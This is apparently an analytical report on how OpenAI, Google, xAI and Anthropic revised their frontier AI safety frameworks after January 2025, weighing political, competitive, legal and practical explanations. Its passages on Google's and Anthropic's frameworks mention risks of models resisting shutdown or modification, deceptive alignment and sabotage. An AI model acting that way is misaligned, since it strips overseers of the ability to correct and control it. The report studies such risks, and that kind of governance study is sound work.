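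The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment, because the researchers found them after their planned tests had failed. Participants also risked only their own winnings, while an AI company's unsafe choices can hurt everyone. Still, if companies behave anything like these players, news that a rival has cut back on safety may influence them more than a speech about danger.

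### The government as a customer and a source of punishment

A company that sells to the government can lose money by displeasing it. In the worked example, lost federal contracts would add to the cost of a pause. Axios describes a severe case from early 2026. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks.

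Anthropic's dispute was about how a customer could use its model, not about when the company would stop training one. It showed that officials were willing to punish a developer for a restriction they disliked, and other developers could reasonably worry about their own restrictions. But this kind of pressure should have little effect on safeguards that officials support or don't notice, such as tests for biological weapons.

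### The reputational price of retreat

Askell and colleagues pointed out that ordinary customers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, so they can't reliably reward the company that made it safer. Much of the reputational benefit of a pause commitment must therefore come from officials, researchers, journalists and the company's own employees. When the government stops asking about safety, the commitment no longer earns the company credit with officials.

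A company can have even less to lose by weakening its safety policy when others have already weakened theirs. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow. A company that follows others also attracts less attention. In the race model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), voluntary commitments led to good outcomes when other developers or an institution punished those who broke them. The White House and Seoul commitments had no formal penalty, so any punishment had to come from disapproval.

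Government disapproval can also improve a company's standing with the public. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts in the days after Anthropic's refusal. That burst of downloads is a reason to doubt that the political turn made safety worthless as a selling point, though it doesn't show that customers will pay for safety over the long term.

### Rival explanations and their predictions

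Market competition can weaken safety without any political pressure. In the basic model of *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures have higher costs and move more slowly, which alone puts them at a disadvantage. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting an industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, and that once there are enough firms, they race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off.

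Companies may also have learned that some of their commitments didn't work, as Anthropic said of its testing schedule in 2024. They may already have been moving away from strict commitments before 2025. Anthropic had added its competitor clause by then, and Rost notes that in mid-2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems.

New laws could also explain why a company loosens its safety policy, though people expect laws to make companies stricter. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain a safety framework and send updates to the EU AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within 30 days. Zhu (2026) found in *Silent Revision* that Anthropic has a separate compliance document, which follows the wording of the California law almost exactly.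 A company might move commitments into such a document, or cut voluntary promises that go beyond the law so that no regulator can hold it to them.

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Timing | Direction | Stated reasons | Companies outside the US | If Washington returns to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political turn | After January 2025, following official signals | Looser on pauses and persuasion; little change on biological weapons or theft | China, US leadership or the lack of federal rules, or no reason | Less loosening, unless they need US contracts or their own government has turned too | Loosening slows or reverses |
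| Market competition | After rivals' releases, or when a company falls behind | Looser wherever a safeguard delays a release | Rivals' behaviour and marginal risk | Similar loosening | Little change unless new rules bind rivals |
| Learning from practice | After a company has applied the rule to real models | Mixed: impractical rules go and gaps get filled | Specific problems with specific rules | Depends on each company's experience | No change |
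| Earlier drift | Gradual, with no break in January 2025 | A continuation of the changes made in 2024 | The same as in 2024 | Similar drift where it had already begun | No change |
| New laws | Around the dates when laws pass or take effect | Stricter on legal duties; other promises cut or moved | Compliance | Similar changes wherever the law applies to them | No change unless the laws change |

The timing of a policy change is limited evidence of its cause, because DeepSeek's release and the political turn came in the same month. Companies' stated reasons are easy to check, but companies choose them for an audience and may think it more respectable to cite their rivals' behavior than to say the White House won't object. Companies outside the United States are an imperfect comparison group because they compete with American developers for the same customers, and the Paris summit showed that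 their own governments were also losing interest in safety.

The most useful evidence is probably which commitments changed. A company under general competitive pressure would likely weaken any commitment that slows it down, including expensive safeguards that the administration wanted to keep.

Even good evidence may not identify a single cause. In the worked example, if r falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the benefit drops to 21, which is still above the cost of 20. If L rises from 100 to 108, the cost rises to 21.6, which is still below the original benefit of 22. Neither change alone would make the company drop its promise, but both together would, because the cost of 21.6 would exceed the benefit of 21. In that case, neither politics nor competition alone would be responsible.

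A return to oversight in Washington should help to separate the effect of politics from that of competition. If companies restored their old commitments soon after the government changed course, that would be strong evidence that politics had mattered. If they didn't, politics might still have caused the original retreat. Suppose that r fell, every company dropped its pause commitment, and S then fell from 12 to 9 because nobody expected the promise any more and it did less for a company's reputation. Even if regulation became as likely as it was at the start (r = 0.5), the benefit would be only 19, and the company still wouldn't bring the commitment back.

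## Revisions by OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI, Google and xAI rewrote published promises after January 2025. Only Google's executives gave a reason that resembled the new official language, and the promise they dropped was not part of the company's safety framework.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google's AI Principles, published in June 2018, listed four kinds of application for which the company would "not design or deploy AI": technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. According to Fortune (2025), Google wrote the principles after employees protested against its part in a Pentagon project to help weapons systems identify targets, and it pulled out of that project.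 Google also said in the principles that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

On 4 February 2025, fifteen days after President Trump's inauguration, Google removed its entire list of AI applications it would not pursue. It now promises to "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether each project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Google can therefore accept a weapons project if it judges the benefits large enough, whereas the old list required it to refuse such projects whatever their benefits.

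Google's *Responsible AI*, by James Manyika, a senior executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the revision. They described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" in a complex geopolitical landscape. They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that "supports national security". They named neither the new administration nor China, though China seems to be the rival they meant. They also gave two less political reasons for the change. Since 2018, AI had become a general-purpose technology, and governments and standards bodies had published their own principles.

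Manyika and Hassabis did not mention in their blog post that the pledge was gone. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the deletion for Bloomberg in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, based on screenshots of the old page. When they asked Google about it, a spokesperson sent them the blog post. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained in a letter published by his office that the closest the post came to acknowledging the deletion was a vague promise to "pursue AI responsibly". A year later, Google (2026) said the update reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", a phrase that does not mention the global competition.

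The timing and stated reasons suggest a political cause, and so does the content, because the old list ruled out work the government might want to buy. But Fortune's observation that AI companies now had fewer federal obligations doesn't explain the change, since Biden's reporting requirement had nothing to do with whether Google built weapons. Vance didn't speak in Paris until a week later. Fifteen days is a short time to rewrite a company's principles, so Google may have started before the new government took office, in anticipation or for its own reasons. Markey cited a 2021 Wired article about Google's renewed closeness to the Pentagon, which suggests that the company had been moving in this direction for years.

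On the same day, Google published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which added recommendations for stronger security and a section on models that might deliberately undermine human control. Google had given up a limit on military work while expanding its plans for catastrophic risks. Both changes are roughly what one would expect from a company responding to a government that wanted to use AI for defence and still worried about stolen models. They are poor evidence that the political turn made Google care less about catastrophic risks.

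### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework 2

OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework on 15 April 2025. The changelog in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists twelve items and covers only some of the changes below.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals without safeguards | No provision | OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Yes |
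| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Risks that "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" | Yes |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | "Deprioritize safety drills" | Yes |
| Outside access | "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted, "when available and feasible" | No |
| Checks on test results | "audited by qualified, independent third-parties" | Internal advisers "may opt to get independent expert opinion" | No |

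The first row is a competitor clause. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and doesn't protect it as well as OpenAI has promised to protect its own. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened before it changes anything. It can then adjust its safeguards in the area concerned if it meets three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
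- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is about marginal risk. If a terrorist can get expert help from an unprotected rival model, OpenAI's refusals may not prevent an attack, though they still cost money and annoy legitimate users. The argument is weaker if the rival later fixes its model, because OpenAI's model could then be easier to misuse. OpenAI did not promise to restore its original safeguards in that case.

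OpenAI presented the third condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's, but the rival's may be very weak. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's safeguards score 90 out of 100 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 20. OpenAI could lower its score to 21 and still meet the third condition. Only the first condition prevents such a large drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

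OpenAI also considers its rivals in routine release decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release, it takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards other developers have used. OpenAI does not have to announce this comparison or meet the three conditions to make it. The framework doesn't specify how much weight the group should give the comparison, so an outsider could not tell whether a rival's weak safeguards had influenced a particular release.

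Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the competitor clause, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Stelling and colleagues object more generally that several developers now measure their risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. Each company could truthfully say that it had added little to the existing danger while the total danger grew.

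OpenAI did not mention China, American leadership or federal policy in its reasons for the revision. It gave four:

- Its coming models would need real safeguards, where earlier ones had been too weak to pose severe risks.
- It was releasing models "more often than ever" and needed automated tests that could keep up.
- A growing number of laboratories were producing frontier models.
- It had learned from another year of work on safety frameworks.

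The third reason is about rivals, but OpenAI used it to argue for sharing safety work, not for relaxing safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the competitor clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". DeepSeek's release three months earlier was an obvious example of such a shift, though OpenAI didn't name it.

OpenAI may also have been following Anthropic, whose policy had contained a competitor clause since October 2024. OpenAI's staff had evidently read that policy, because a footnote in the new framework cites the updated version as the parallel for OpenAI's new reports on capabilities and safeguards. If they took the idea for the clause from there, it predates the political turn. Politics might explain why OpenAI did not copy Anthropic's promise to press the US government for regulation if Anthropic ever used the clause.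 That kind of lobbying looked much less promising by April 2025, but OpenAI may never have considered it.

#### Persuasion

In the beta, OpenAI rated a model's persuasion risk as high if the model could match a "country-wide change agent" and so "dramatically affect elections". OpenAI could not release such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk to medium. The first of the document's two example scenarios involved such a model.

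Version 2 covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't qualify, but didn't specify which criteria it failed. A slow shift in public opinion would probably fail the last criterion, and any deaths caused by a manipulated election would also be hard to count.

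OpenAI said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would handle persuasion by continuing to restrict political campaigning and lobbying with its products and investigate influence operations. Fortune reported the criticism that mandatory testing for disinformation risks had become a voluntary consideration. The old rule could have kept a model from customers, whereas a ban on campaigning applies only once they have it. But a persuasive model isn't necessarily dangerous, since Fortune also cites research by Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories.

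The political explanation predicts this change better than any of OpenAI's others, because persuasion is so close to misinformation. But OpenAI made the change three months before the White House proposed removing misinformation from federal guidance. Vance had already spoken against ideological bias in AI, so the company could have guessed which way officials were leaning. In the same passage, though, OpenAI wrote that it was supporting state bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-generated content, which a company trying to keep quiet about manipulation would be unlikely to mention. OpenAI also kept deception, which it had tested for under the old persuasion category. Version 2 lists it as a subject for research, in a category on models that undermine their own safeguards.

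#### Outside access and pauses

The beta version promised access to researchers and governments without conditions. Under version 2, OpenAI will work with outside testers if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. That passage doesn't mention government testers. Zhu points out that none of the twelve changelog items records that OpenAI dropped the old commitment. The changelog also doesn't record that OpenAI dropped the promised independent audits of test results, although it kept outside audits of its security.

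OpenAI gave no reason for cutting its promise of government access, so the evidence about the cause is only circumstantial. The promise may have earned OpenAI less credit after the federal government dropped its reporting requirement. But the new administration wanted its own experts to examine models for weapons and cyber risks, and OpenAI kept working with the renamed US safety institute. OpenAI therefore did not need to cut the promise to please officials. A commercial explanation is simpler, since outside testing takes time and OpenAI was releasing models more often. The Decoder noted that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

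OpenAI's treatment of pauses also counts against a purely political explanation. The political turn should have made pause commitments especially unattractive, yet OpenAI kept one. If a model reaches the highest capability threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, the company's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This commitment did not restrict OpenAI's work in April 2025, and it may change before it ever does, because OpenAI expects to update the framework again before any model reaches that threshold.

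OpenAI later published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act. In it, OpenAI says it will retain the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. This is some evidence that OpenAI was not cutting its voluntary promises back to the legal minimum, though it does not show that OpenAI will keep any particular promise.

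### Google's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September, added a capability threshold for "harmful manipulation", five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, a very similar risk, from its own framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale as a result.

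Google's decision is evidence against the view that politics drove OpenAI's. Google faced the same White House, and it acted two months after the administration had proposed removing misinformation from government guidance. If fear of officials had been decisive, one would expect Google to have avoided the subject. The two companies may have had different things to lose, or Google may have thought that "manipulation" sounded less political than "misinformation". The facts would be explained equally well if the two safety teams disagreed about what counts as a severe risk.

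Google called its new threshold for manipulation exploratory and warned that it might change substantially. For models that reach it, Google recommended the same level of security as for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It argued against more expensive security on the grounds that manipulation does its damage slowly and society can defend itself.

Google also expanded its plans for models that resist control. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with the possibility that a model might try to stop people from switching it off or modifying it. The previous version of Google's framework already listed deceptive alignment as a risk, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025). Google added a requirement for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It must now review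 a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before it uses such a model on a large scale inside the company. It previously applied these reviews only to external launches. The new requirement could slow Google's own research, which suggests that the company was not only trying to move faster.

#### Marginal risk in release decisions

Google did give itself more discretion over what to release. When it judges whether a dangerous model is safe enough for the public, it can consider the capabilities and protections of other publicly available models. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". It can also consider its security against theft adequate if it matches what other developers use for comparable models, even when that falls short of the level Google recommends.

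This works as a competitor clause, but a looser one than OpenAI's. Google does not have to announce that it has relied on a rival's weaker safeguards, or keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The comparison is one factor among several in an internal review. But Google left it out of the release criteria for models that could accelerate AI research, perhaps because the danger there comes partly from Google's own use of the model.

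Google defended its approach by arguing that safety is a "global public good" and that some protections help society much less if only one company adopts them. It recommended a very high level of security for models that could fully automate AI research, but insisted that the whole field would have to adopt it. The argument is persuasive for model weights, because guarding one copy well achieves little if thieves can steal an equivalent model elsewhere. But any developer can use it to justify waiting for the others, and then nobody acts first. In the past, a government might have broken the deadlock by setting a minimum standard for everyone. By September 2025 the US government was unlikely to set one, so the political turn may have made Google's argument more convincing without being the reason for it.

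#### The missing "2x"

One of Google's thresholds covers models that speed up AI development. Under version 2.0, a model crossed it if progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 dropped the number, and the phrase became "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu contrasts this change with Google's announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, in which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment.

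Under the old wording, outsiders could argue that Google had reached its own threshold if work that took a year in the early 2020s now took six months. In Google's defence, the "e.g." made the figure only an example, and there is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress. But the new wording has no multiplier or dates, so "historical rates" could eventually include years in which AI was already speeding up research, which would make further acceleration look smaller.

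Nothing in American politics required this change. Officials had shown no interest in how Google defined research acceleration, and OpenAI kept numbers in its equivalent threshold. OpenAI's most severe level is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. As AI takes over more research, a company approaching a numerical limit has a practical reason to want a vaguer one. Google has not said whether it considered this.

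Flynn and colleagues attributed the revision to work with outside experts, lessons from using earlier versions, and evolving best practice. They did not mention rivals, China or the administration, although rivals feature heavily in the framework itself. They grouped the changes by theme rather than listing each one, and the framework's history section gives only the dates of earlier versions.

The influence of European law is easier to see than that of American politics. Google now promises to check regularly whether its framework is suitable for managing "systemic risk". As Stelling and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Google also promises to update the framework at least once a year, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to reassess theirs at least every twelve months. These European rules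 can account for some of the new procedures, including the longer description of how Google assesses risk, but not for the loss of the "2x".

### xAI's five versions

xAI, which makes the Grok models, released its first draft framework on 10 February 2025, the day before Vance spoke in Paris. It was just in time for the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul. The new president had been in office for three weeks and had already revoked Biden's order, yet a promise made to other governments the year before still seems to have produced a document. xAI issued a slightly altered draft ten days later and further versions in August 2025, December 2025 and June 2026.

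xAI published no changelog, marked-up text or announcement explaining any of these revisions. Every other developer in Zhu's study gave some account of each revision. Zhu had to compare the texts to find out what xAI had changed. The study counted material changes, meaning those that alter what a commitment covers, when it applies, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what consequences follow.

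| xAI revision | Commitments in the earlier version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| February to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

The weakening share is the proportion of materially changed existing commitments that a company weakened, removed or moved to another document. For xAI it was 63% in August 2025, 25% in December and 71% in June 2026. The June figure is about the same as that for Google's Framework 3.0, so xAI stands out more for its silence than for the direction of its changes. These shares are a rough guide to how much xAI retreated, because a small adjustment counts the same as the loss of a major safeguard and Zhu classified the changes with the help of an AI model.

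The lack of explanation removes one of the main ways to test for a political cause. A company that had loosened its policy because the White House no longer minded might well say nothing, but xAI also said nothing about the December revision, which mostly added and strengthened commitments. Silence seems to be its normal practice, so it isn't evidence of a motive. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise. Anyone can still compare xAI's texts, as Zhu did, but the comparison doesn't show why xAI changed them.

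xAI revised its policy in August 2025, a month after Trump's AI Action Plan, when there were strong political signals in favour of speed. The revision weakened more commitments than it strengthened. On its own, this is consistent with the political explanation, but it is also consistent with xAI replacing an early draft, written to a deadline, with a policy it actually intended to use.

xAI's December revision came shortly before California's law on safety frameworks took effect on 1 January 2026. Eight of its nine material changes strengthened or added a commitment, as one would expect from a company preparing for a legal duty. Federal policy had not become friendlier to regulation, since Trump signed his order against state AI laws that same month. If xAI was responding to a government at all, it was more likely California's than the federal government.

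xAI's June 2026 revision is the hardest to attribute to the political turn. The company weakened, removed or moved half of its existing commitments in the same month that Trump signed an order reviving some of the tasks in Biden's. If federal indifference had caused the earlier loosening, a return to oversight should have slowed any further loosening. However, companies prepare revisions in advance, and xAI may have finished this one before it knew about the order. It may also have been responding to existing law. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, according to Stelling and colleagues, so every voluntary promise in a framework could expose its developer to a fine.

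Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's June revision but found no published justification, which California law requires for a "material modification". It is unclear whether xAI broke the law, because the statute does not define that term and applies it to the framework as a whole, whereas Zhu counted changes to individual commitments.

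## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework on 24 February 2026 and removed the pause commitment, citing the political climate as one of its reasons. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not cited politics for any change to their frameworks. Anthropic had also made the most demanding promise of the four companies.

### The promise before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. By then, Anthropic had loosened two of the rules supporting that commitment.

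On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat groups, so the rule added needless complexity. The same version added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. On 14 May, in version 2.2, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month.

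### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the old rules into a list of what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of what it thinks every leading developer should do. The company says it "cannot commit to following" the second list unilaterally.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
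|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with much stronger security |
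| Having enough access and autonomy to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the models will not commit such sabotage |
| Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review of risk | A strong argument covering attacks by leading states, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

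The biggest losses are in safeguards that Anthropic had not yet had to build. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, note that the old policy committed Anthropic to Security Level 4, a standard from the think tank RAND for protecting model weights against theft by states. The new policy only recommends it. Anthropic also no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher, it will make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation.

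Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its channels for staff to report violations, and the roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. It also added two kinds of document:

- The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic will grade its own progress, but it says that these are not hard commitments. It will try not to make a goal easier just because it has failed to reach it.
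- Risk Reports, published every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. They cover public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk.

An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a model at the AI research threshold in the table's last row and its public version leaves out important information. Anthropic said that it was working towards broader review but that no established organisations did this kind of work.

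### Rivals as the starting point

In 2023, Anthropic limited its exception for reckless rivals to an "extreme emergency". It broadened the exception into the competitor clause in October 2024, before the change of administration. Under both versions, strong safeguards were the default and Anthropic needed a reason to lower them. Williams and Freund point out that weaker safeguards have been the default since February 2026, so Anthropic now needs a reason to raise them.

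Those reasons are in Appendix A, which contains three commitments about competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon match a "highly capable" model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.
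- If one rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" refers to the AI research threshold, so neither promise to delay applies to a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither promise applies, either, if Anthropic has even one close rival whose safeguards are poor or unknown, which is the most likely situation. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. Under the 2024 clause, that uncertainty would have left the strong safeguards in place.

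City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* described the new rule as allowing Anthropic to continue if a competitor has already released a similar system. That description is closer to the 2024 clause than to version 3.0, under which Anthropic has no duty to stop even if it is the first to reach a dangerous capability.

### The collective action argument

Anthropic justified the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so one company's restraint achieves little unless the others join in. If one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the careless developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models or influence policy. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

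The argument that stopping would make the world less safe holds only if Anthropic's safety research removes more risk than its models add. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rivals' models create a 10% risk of catastrophe, Anthropic's models add one percentage point, and its safety research removes two. The total is 9% if Anthropic continues and 10% if it stops. If the research removes only half a point, continuing raises the total to 10.5%, and Anthropic should stop. Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much risk its models add or its research removes. The calculation also omits any risk that Anthropic adds by making its rivals hurry.

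If Anthropic relies on its marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to seek regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

### Anthropic's published reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic credited the original policy with pushing staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests, at a reasonable cost. It wrote that other companies and several governments had also copied the idea of a framework. But it gave three reasons why the policy's design would not work at higher capability levels.

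One problem was a "zone of ambiguity" in testing. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but it now had only a weak case.

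The political reason for removing the commitment was an "anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level". City AM reported that a spokesperson also cited the lack of federal regulation.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that it could not meet the higher requirements alone. RAND's top security standard is designed to stop the most capable states. RAND considers it impossible to meet at present and thinks that meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

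### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, published a longer explanation on the same day and said he was speaking for himself. He had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the rewrite the following month. He said its main purpose was to correct design flaws. He was disappointed by how little interest there was in strong regulation, but said he had known about this for some time and that it had not prompted the change.

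The flaw Karnofsky described most fully was an incentive to underestimate danger. Anthropic's leaders thought their models could plausibly cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build defences against state-backed thieves in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing the company down almost as much. If staff concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, the policy could therefore do the company enormous damage. He felt strong pressure to find that models fell short of the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

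He also thought the old goals motivated people poorly. Protection against misuse had been difficult but feasible, and many teams had worked together to achieve it. The next level of security seemed so remote that staff could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline never came. He compared working toward the new Roadmap to aiming for a personal best in a race, which he said makes a runner faster than aiming for a world record.

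Anthropic's official text called the situation a collective action problem, but Karnofsky doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem at all. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, companies are unlikely to solve the problem by reassuring each other, and Appendix A, from which he himself expected little, will rarely matter.

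### Two readings of the evidence

Statements from Anthropic and its staff are the most direct evidence in any of these cases that politics affected a safety framework. The company's 2023 strategy relied on the hope that, by the time its models reached the higher levels, governments would be helping to impose safeguards that no firm could manage alone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes several Anthropic employees on the change. One of them, the researcher Sam Bowman, said the company had misjudged how promising the environment for policy and coordination would be. Another, Drake Thomas, recalls internal discussion of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, the month Trump took office. Karnofsky's campaign began in the same month as Vance's speech.

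The same dates can support the opposite reading. In January 2025 there was no Action Plan and no order against state laws, and the problems that Karnofsky describes came from trying to apply the policy. Anthropic had already broadened its competitor clause under Biden. RAND's top security standard would have been out of reach under any president. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic may also have found it more comfortable to blame Washington than to tell the public that a pause would lose it too many customers.

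The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Karnofsky denied that a recent discovery about regulation had prompted the revision, but a condition he had known about for a year could still be a cause. He also wrote that the situation might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power. In the worked example of a company deciding whether to keep its promise, the chance of binding rules (r) was low, and the chance of having to pause (t) was rising as models approached the thresholds. The rising chance of a pause better explains why Anthropic acted when it did. The low chance of binding rules helps to explain why it removed the promise instead of waiting for governments to make it easier to keep.

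The political turn's contribution to the low r is harder to determine. Congress had not passed a law requiring frameworks under Biden either, and a rule strong enough to make every rival pause was never close to being adopted. Thomas gave three reasons why the original approach had not become law: political will had changed, other companies had not adopted much of it, and precise thresholds were hard to write years in advance.

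The revision is only partly consistent with political pressure. Anthropic kept its protections against biological weapons, which the administration cared about, and dropped its pause commitment, which was hard to reconcile with a race against China. But it also weakened its promise of security against foreign states, although officials wanted to protect American models from theft. The cost and difficulty of that security better explain the downgrade. The Pentagon's ultimatum over military uses of Claude came in the same week as the revision, but the rewrite had taken a year, so it can't have been a response to the ultimatum.

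### Assessments and objections

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but became more positive as they studied it. They compared three options for Anthropic at a higher threshold: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use the 2024 exception, or drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They thought the third was best. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk its own models added. Version 3.0 doesn't fully remove that temptation, because Anthropic can still defend a release by its marginal risk, but the company can now admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop work on it.

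They still thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, and they doubted that a worrying Risk Report would have the same effect. They were less troubled than others because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They also thought Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if regulation was the only solution to its problem, and that it could have promised minimum spending on safety or board approval for the most capable models without giving up much.

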